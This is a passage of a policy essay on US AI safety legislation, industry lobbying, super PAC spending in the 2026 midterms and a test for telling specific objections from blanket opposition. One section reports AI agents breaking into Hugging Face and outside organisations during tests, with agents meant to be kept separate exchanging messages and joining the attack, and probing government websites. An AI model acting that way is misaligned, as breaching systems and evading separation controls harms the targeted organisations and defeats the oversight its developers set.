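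Campaign money can also influence legislators without being spent. Leading the Future's network still had $34 million in cash shortly before the election, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, said the aim was to frighten legislators into "not sticking their necks out" on AI safety (Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*). Filings would not show that a legislator had dropped a bill for fear of becoming a target.

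### Alex Bores and New York's 12th district

Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in Manhattan in 2026. By mid-February a Leading the Future affiliate had spent $1.1 million attacking him, and Public First's Democratic arm then spent its first $450,000 supporting him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). The two networks eventually spent $21.3 million on the race, out of the $50.7 million that Sledge found they had spent on primaries.

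Bores lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher, by 35 per cent to 39, although more AI money was spent for him than against him. Public First's Democratic arm had spent between $13 million and $15 million supporting him, depending on the count, and Think Big had spent about $8.3 million opposing him.

A few investors were willing to spend millions to keep one state legislator out of Congress, but it is unclear whether their money beat him. Lasher had the support of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and several other candidates divided the vote. The attacks decided the race if they moved just over 2% of voters from Bores to Lasher, but the spending on Bores's side may have moved as many the other way. Some of the attacks were also about his old job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities, so the result is weak evidence of what voters thought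 of the RAISE Act. Josh Vlasto, a strategist for Leading the Future, even told CNBC that the group supported the act.

Experiments on campaigning give some reason to think the money could have mattered. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), combined 49 field experiments and found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of about zero on voters' choices in general elections. They found effects more often in primaries, where voters cannot choose by party. Leading the Future preferred primaries because it thought money had more effect there, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

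Two other politicians who wrote state AI laws, Scott Wiener in California and Manny Rutinel in Colorado, won seats in Congress in November with help from Public First. By NDTV Profit's count, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. Those rates are weak evidence of how well either group persuaded voters, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Its largest general-election spending, $5.2 million according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, went to support Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points.

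### Research on industry influence

Regulatory capture means that policy comes to serve the regulated industry at the public's expense. Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about it for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen named agenda-setting as a way this happens, with companies influencing which problems policymakers discuss, and 13 named direct advocacy such as lobbying. Ten mentioned influence over academics, for instance through research funding, and nine mentioned control of information. The experts worried that capture would leave AI with no rules, weak rules, or rules that put too much weight on some goals and too little on others.

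These numbers reflect what informed people think happens, not how often it happens. With only 17 interviews, a channel that most experts missed would barely show up in the results, and the study did not compare bills that companies lobbied on with similar bills they ignored. The interviews also predate the AI super PACs. Still, the emphasis on agenda-setting is useful because it suggests that the most effective lobbying may happen before a bill exists.

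In an experiment reported in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016), a campaign group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings and told a random selection of them that the attendees were donors. Senior officials made themselves available to those groups three to four times as often. The experiment did not test whether these meetings changed votes. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 policy issues in Washington and found only a weak link between a side's resources and its success. Defenders of the status quo had the advantage, which helps opponents of new AI laws as long as no law exists.

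### What voters think

Voters are much more worried about AI than the industry's donors are. Two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit. In a CNBC survey reported by UA.News, 52 per cent of registered voters wanted companies to pause advanced AI development until Congress passed rules, while 32 per cent wanted it to continue.

NBC also found that 56 per cent of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Because the question covered both, the result cannot separate concern about dangerous models from concern about electricity bills. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area but still voted Republican.

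Local ballots are a clearer test of opinion, but only about data centres. Voters in ten states considered 41 measures to restrict them and sided against the industry in all but one, according to a tally in The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Someone who votes against a data centre because of its noise may have no view on whether its owner should hire an auditor.

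Opinion about a specific safety bill depends heavily on how the pollster describes it. In the summer of 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found between 59 and 70 per cent support for SB 1047 in three polls of Californians. CalChamber told respondents that the bill would create a new agency and could make small start-ups pay tens of millions of dollars in fines, and its poll found 28 per cent in favour and 46 per cent against. The wide gap suggests that most people had no settled opinion of the bill, though the polls were not a controlled experiment.

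Party cues can have a similar effect. In *Party over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen gave American students descriptions of generous and strict welfare plans. They tended to support whichever plan they believed their own party backed, even when it went against their usual views. If voters treat AI safety the same way, the broad agreement in current polls could shrink once one party is clearly identified with the issue.

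### The summer incidents and the White House accord

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. METR later found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI revealed in September that its agents had also probed US government websites.

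The incidents killed nobody and fell far short of the catastrophic harm that the laws describe, but they weakened the claim that loss of control was purely theoretical. Because they happened at companies that had published safety frameworks for years, they also made it harder to argue that voluntary promises were enough. On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. Three days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking the industry and governments to control the pace of development, and Altman agreed with him.

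Trump still rejected binding limits. In mid-September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

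A voluntary accord suited him for several reasons, though one can only infer how much each mattered. He could sign it without Congress, five weeks before an election in which AI had become a problem for his party. Nazzaro and Frazin report that the Republicans' Senate campaign committee had called data centres an "anchor hanging around" one candidate's neck. The accord also let him respond to the incidents while claiming that the United States would not slow down for China. The companies gained a safety promise they could point to without risking a fine.

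The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, so a developer that broke its promise and falsely claimed to have hired an auditor could still face a case. But the commission would have to choose to bring it, and the accord gives state attorneys general and injured people no new rights.

### After the midterms

Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the new House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. AI was only one of several reasons for this result. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran, as The Straits Times' *US midterms* points out.

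The new majorities can hold hearings and demand documents without Trump's agreement, but they cannot easily pass a safety law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need four Republican votes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives if every Democrat votes in favour. Some Republicans may support a safety law. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, co-chairs a new House caucus on AI safety and sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act with Lieu.

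Democrats also disagree among themselves. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would take work away from their committees. The party may move faster in the states, where it gained six governorships and the attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Companies have started to adjust, and Nvidia, which faces investigations over its chip sales to China, has looked for Democratic lobbyists. Leading the Future says it will keep spending through the 2028 campaign.

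## Telling a specific concern from opposition to any rule

Congress and several state legislatures will take up AI safety bills again in January 2027, and many of the companies and associations that fought the earlier bills will write to them. A legislator reading such a letter needs to know whether changing a clause would satisfy the writer. Five questions help, though they are only a rule of thumb that nobody has tested on a large set of letters:

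1. Does the objector name a provision and the harm it would do?
2. Does the objector offer a change?
3. Does the objector's position move when legislators make the change?
4. Does the objector take the same position before other legislatures and at other times?
5. Does the objector hold the position at some cost to itself?

Naming a clause and proposing an amendment is weak evidence that a critic has a specific concern, because a trade association with a good lawyer can do both for a bill it wants to kill. Changing position after the bill is amended is much stronger evidence. Imagine 100 critics of a bill, of whom 50 would accept a suitably changed version and 50 would oppose any version. Suppose 40 of the first group and 20 of the second propose amendments. A critic who proposes one then has a 67 per cent chance (40/60) of being persuadable. The legislature makes the changes, and 24 of the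 40 persuadable critics soften their position, but only one of the other 20 does. The chance of being persuadable is now 96 per cent (24/25) for a critic who softens and 46 per cent (16/35) for one who doesn't. The second figure isn't lower because the legislature may have fixed only part of what a persuadable critic disliked.

The question about cost comes from a familiar idea in economics. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that when a speaker faces no penalty for what they say, a listener learns less the further apart their interests are. So a legislator learns little when a company says a rule on its own business would be a disaster, and more when the company backs a rule that costs it money.

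| Position | Names a provision and harm | Offers a change | Moves after a change | Consistent | Cost to itself | Most likely reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic on SB 1047, 2024 | Yes | Yes, in detail | Yes | Yes | Some | Specific concern |
| Anthropic's draft bill, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Partly | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI on SB 1047, 2024 | Mainly who enforces | No | Asked for none | Partly | None visible | Unclear |
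| OpenAI's call for national rules, 2026 | Differing state laws | Yes, a national law | Unclear | Partly | Unclear | Accepts some binding rules |
| Andreessen Horowitz, 2024–25 | Yes | No wording | No | Yes | None visible | Opposed to duties on model development |
| CalChamber, 2024–25 | Yes | A different bill later | Slightly | Partly | None visible | Unclear, closer to general opposition |
| Fei-Fei Li, 2024–25 | Yes | An offer to help, no wording | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Specific concern |

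### Anthropic

In July 2024 Anthropic said it would support SB 1047 if Wiener made all the changes it requested, and might or might not if he made only some. He made about half, and the company moved from not supporting the bill to thinking that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Communications of the ACM's *California's AI Act Vetoed* counts this as an endorsement. That overstates Anthropic's position, because the company wrote in its letter, "we are not certain of this".

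SB 53 included some of what Wiener had refused in 2024, such as the 15-day deadline for incident reports that Anthropic had asked for. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it said it still preferred federal rules but that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It had made the same point about Congress a year earlier, so its position on state laws was consistent. It also opposed the Illinois liability shield in 2026, although the shield would have protected the company in court.

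Anthropic's draft for Congress is harder to judge. In August 2024 the company wrote that more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, once best practices were better established. In its statement on SB 53, it wanted regulators to be able to update the rules. Two years after the August letter, its draft gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for outside evaluators. Anthropic may think that best practices are still too unsettled. In the reply that thezvi reproduced, Cimino, its head of federal affairs, also promised proposals on evaluators and on how the government could adjust the pace of development. Until Anthropic publishes them, it is unclear whether the company has changed its mind about prescriptive rules or is just late in proposing them.

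### OpenAI

OpenAI's (2024) letter to Wiener of 21 August 2024 asked for no amendments. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is a little unfair, because OpenAI did object to giving enforcement to the state's Attorney General and a new state board. But it objected because both were state bodies, so California could not have met the objection by redrafting the bill.

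OpenAI wrote that it supported federal regulation and named three bills in Congress that it had endorsed. It said one gave congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, another widened access to research computing, and the third supported AI education. It did not describe any of them as placing a safety duty on developers, so a reader in 2024 could not tell whether OpenAI wanted binding federal rules or was pointing to Congress because Congress was unlikely to pass any.

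In 2026 OpenAI backed Illinois's audits, proposed that Congress adopt the three state laws, and in September called for mandatory national safety rules. These positions support the more generous reading of the 2024 letter. They do not fit the letter perfectly, because the Illinois law covers the risk of chemical and biological weapons, which OpenAI had argued states should leave to the federal government.

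The timing also matters. By September 2026 three states had frontier laws and OpenAI's own agents had broken into another company, so the realistic alternative to a national law was more state laws. In *Business Power and Social Policy* (2002), a study of American employers and the welfare state, Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson argued that businesses often come to accept a law because they expect something worse, so their support is poor evidence of what they would have chosen. OpenAI's support for a federal bill that lets states keep stricter laws, such as Trahan's rewrite, would be clearer evidence, because the company would be accepting duties without getting a uniform national rule in return.

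### Andreessen Horowitz and CalChamber

Andreessen Horowitz sent Wiener one of the most detailed letters against SB 1047, listing seven complaints under separate headings. It also argued that the bill was unnecessary because existing law already makes it a crime to build biological weapons or launch large cyberattacks. Rewording the bill could not answer that objection. The argument is also weak, because those laws punish the attacker and do nothing about a developer that carelessly helped. The firm added that technology companies had historically been free to develop products "largely unfettered by regulation" until release, and it wanted to keep that freedom.

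Two of the firm's legal objections are hard to satisfy together. It argued that the bill burdened interstate commerce too heavily, and also that the bill would not reach developers outside California, so companies could escape it by moving. Lawyers often make alternative arguments like these, but if legislators extended the bill's reach to prevent escape, they would strengthen the objection about interstate commerce.

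Wiener removed the perjury penalty, one of the firm's main complaints, but Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* still listed the firm among the amended bill's opponents. In 2025 Perault and Ramaswamy, who work at the firm, again argued that states should punish harmful uses of AI rather than regulate its development. The firm has consistently opposed placing a duty on developers.

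CalChamber is a more mixed case. Its *Floor Alert* (2024) acknowledged the August amendments on perjury and on the timing of training, but told legislators that no amount of clarification could fix the bill. On 6 September, CalChamber (2024) wrote to Newsom that "there was no fixing this bill", but said it would support something similar through an executive order or a "bill next year".

The next year, Wiener introduced SB 53, which left out the duty of care, shutdown requirement and customer checks that CalChamber had attacked in its letter to Newsom. The bill kept the computing threshold, which CalChamber also disliked. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 53 listed CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet as opposed unless amended. That position is softer than calling a bill unfixable, but it is not the support that CalChamber had suggested it might give. In the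 heading of its letter, the Business Software Alliance opposed SB 53 without any such condition (BSA (2025)).

CalChamber had argued since its first letter, in March 2024, that the federal government was already dealing with the issue (CalChamber (2024)). In January 2025 Trump revoked the executive order behind much of that federal work. This removed one of CalChamber's main reasons to wait, but the association still opposed a state law. By contrast, the column in Communications of the ACM preferred national rules but conceded that California might have to lead, because Trump was less likely than Biden to address the largest risks.

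### Academic critics

Li (2024), in an opinion article in Fortune, objected to the bill's shutdown requirement, its $100 million threshold and its rule making developers responsible for other people's misuse. She invited Wiener to work with her but suggested no wording. The cognitive scientist Marcus replied in *Dear Fei-Fei* that she had misread the bill and had done too little to offer an alternative.

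One of Li's complaints was that a bill about catastrophes did not deal with bias or deepfakes. Wiener could have answered this complaint only by writing a different bill, and other legislators were already doing so. Newsom signed 19 other AI bills that year, and two of them regulated deepfakes, according to Communications of the ACM.

Li's later work is better evidence of her views. She and Jennifer Chayes, another critic of SB 1047, helped lead the expert group whose advice on disclosure Wiener used for SB 53. People who opposed every rule would be unlikely to have given that advice. Li published her article nine days before the August amendments to SB 1047, so it is unclear whether they changed her opinion of the bill.

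Li also had a possible commercial interest. Fortune (2024) reported that her start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million. The bill would have covered World Labs only if it had spent $100 million on computing power for one model. Academics without start-ups also disagreed about the bill. CalChamber reported that researchers at seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California wrote letters against it. Yoshua Bengio (2024), a pioneer of deep learning, defended the bill in a published reply to Li, and Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell also supported it.

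### Did the forecasts come true?

Opponents of SB 1047 made predictions that were testable in principle. OpenAI expected engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California, and Andreessen Horowitz expected developers to build their products elsewhere. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, warned that the bill could freeze open-source AI at its 2024 level, according to Campus Technology. CalChamber warned of a "potentially devastating" effect on the whole AI ecosystem, yet put the possible loss of state tax revenue in the tens of millions of dollars. That is less than 0.05 per cent of the more than $200 billion that California's general fund takes in each year.

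SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and no systematic study of its effects seems to exist yet. So far, AI companies do not appear to be leaving California because of it. OpenAI and Anthropic are still based in San Francisco, and within weeks of the law taking effect, OpenAI released the coding model that the Midas Project complained about. OpenAI then supported a stricter law in Illinois. Cimino said that Anthropic had taken the risk threshold in its federal draft directly from California law. The companies would be unlikely to support similar rules elsewhere if SB 53 were doing them serious harm.

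Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener had called the prediction that companies would leave California a "tired argument", since the bill would still have applied to a company that moved away but kept serving Californians.

SB 53 is a poor test of what opponents predicted about SB 1047, because legislators had removed most of the provisions those predictions were based on. The AI Alliance was worried about how a developer could build a shutdown control into a model that other people had already downloaded, but SB 53 requires no such control. Its heavier duties also don't apply to start-ups with less than $500 million in revenue. SB 53 would do little damage whether or not the opponents were right about SB 1047, so a lack of damage in 2026 is consistent with both views. The Illinois audits, which start in 2028, will give better evidence about the cost of audits, but none about a release ban.

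### What earlier regulations cost

Other industries have made similar forecasts, and researchers have compared some of them with what happened. Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson examined 28 regulations, mostly on the environment and workplace safety, in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000). The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 and too low for 3.

Most of the forecasts behind that result came from government agencies rather than from companies fighting a rule. The forecasters were better at estimating the cost of removing each unit of pollution, or of making each workplace safer, than at estimating how much pollution companies would remove or how many workplaces they would make safer. For rules from the two main American agencies in the sample, they underestimated the unit cost about as often as they overestimated it. Total costs were often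 lower than forecast because some companies did not comply or had less to change than the forecasters thought. In those cases the rule probably also achieved less than expected.

*Polluted Data* (1997), by Eban Goodstein and Hart Hodges, found bigger errors in the cost estimates for a dozen environmental rules. In nearly every case, the early estimate was at least double the later one. The paper could include only rules for which somebody had made a second estimate, and those may not be typical. Goodstein and Hodges also favoured stricter environmental rules.

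In the closest precedent for an audit requirement, the regulator badly underestimated the work. In 2003 the US Securities and Exchange Commission estimated that new checks on companies' financial controls would cost an average of about $91,000 a year, not counting the outside auditor's fee. By 2009 companies subject to the full audits were spending about $2.3 million a year, including the fee, which explains only part of the gap.

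Engineers often find cheaper ways to cut pollution once a rule gives them a reason to look. The cost of an audit depends more on how cautiously auditors and lawyers read the law, and a cautious reading can raise it. Legislators therefore have some reason to doubt forecasts of ruinous costs, but no good reason to assume that an AI audit will cost half of what the industry expects.

### Rules that help large developers

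Supporters of regulation should face the same questions. A large company may back a rule because smaller rivals cannot afford to comply, so asking what a position costs its holder can give a misleading answer. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue spends $10 million a year complying with a duty that keeps out a rival, which would otherwise have taken 1 per cent of the developer's sales. At a profit margin of 20 per cent, those sales are worth $40 million a year, so the rule leaves the developer $30 million a year better off.

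There is evidence that regulation can make a market more concentrated. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, tracked more than 27,000 websites to study the effect of the EU's data protection law. In the week after enforcement began, the sites used 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers for EU visitors. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, including Google and Facebook, and concentration in that market rose by 17 per cent. Most of the overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted longer among advertising suppliers.

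Exempting small companies changes who bears the burden. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (2022), by Francesco Trebbi and Miao Ben Zhang, estimates the share of American employers' wage bills spent on regulatory work. The share was highest at workplaces with around 500 employees. If frontier AI follows that pattern, the developer with the best reason to complain about California's law is one that has just passed $500 million in revenue, rather than a start-up or a much larger company.

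Andreessen Horowitz claimed that SB 1047 would increase market concentration and help big technology companies. But Google, Meta and OpenAI, three of the largest developers, all opposed the bill. They may have misjudged their own interests, but more probably they thought the risk of lawsuits outweighed any advantage over smaller rivals. SB 53, which OpenAI and Meta welcomed after Newsom signed it, is closer to a law that large companies might choose for themselves. But to protect large companies from smaller rivals it would have to burden those rivals, and it exempts most of them.

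Anthropic had a clearer reason than most to want a duty to publish safety plans. It already had a plan, which it called a "reasonable burden" for companies able to train such large models, and it complained in August 2024 that some competitors had none. A law would have added little to its costs and more to theirs. Supporters of SB 1047 saw this difference in costs as a reason for a law, arguing that without one, developers that spend money on safety lose ground to those that don't. A company would have asked for this duty whether it wanted to burden its rivals or feared that some were reckless.

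Supporters make forecasts too. In August 2024 Anthropic wrote that serious misuse of AI might become possible in as little as one to three years. In November 2025 it reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. These attacks partly support the forecast on cyberattacks, but no AI model is yet known to have helped cause harm on the scale the safety bills describe.

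### When the questions mislead

A speaker's motives do not determine whether an objection is correct. In 2009 Philip Morris supported a law that gave the US Food and Drug Administration power to regulate tobacco. Competitors called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because its limits on advertising would protect the leading brand. Many public health groups also supported the law, and the company's commercial interest in it did not make them wrong.

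A self-interested objection deserves more weight when people with different interests share it. Andreessen Horowitz complained that SB 1047 set no minimum cost for fine-tuning. Ten days earlier Anthropic, which was much friendlier to the bill, had asked for a minimum of $10 million, or 10 per cent of the original model's cost if that was higher. Wiener could reasonably conclude that the missing minimum was a real flaw without deciding whether he trusted either company.

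A sincere objection can also be wrong. Li wrote that developers would hesitate to build on open models if they feared that somebody would delete the programs they had downloaded. Two months earlier, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had written that downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch", because developers had to be able to shut down only the models they controlled. The bill's wording was looser than the committee claimed, as Andreessen Horowitz pointed out, but it did not order developers to disable copies on other people's computers.

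Detailed demands can be a way to delay a rule. *Constructing "Sound Science" and "Good Epidemiology"* (2001), Elisa Ong and Stanton Glantz's study of the tobacco industry's internal documents, found that Philip Morris had promoted strict technical standards for medical studies. The standards sounded like a neutral concern for quality but would have made it much harder for regulators to act on second-hand smoke. An AI company could likewise ask legislators to wait for agreed testing standards and then object to every draft of those standards.

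Legislators can make that tactic harder by asking an objector, before they amend a bill, to state in writing which changes would win its support. Anthropic volunteered such a list in July 2024. An objector that refuses may just need to consult its members, but one that gets every change it listed and still opposes the bill has shown that its opposition goes beyond those specific concerns.
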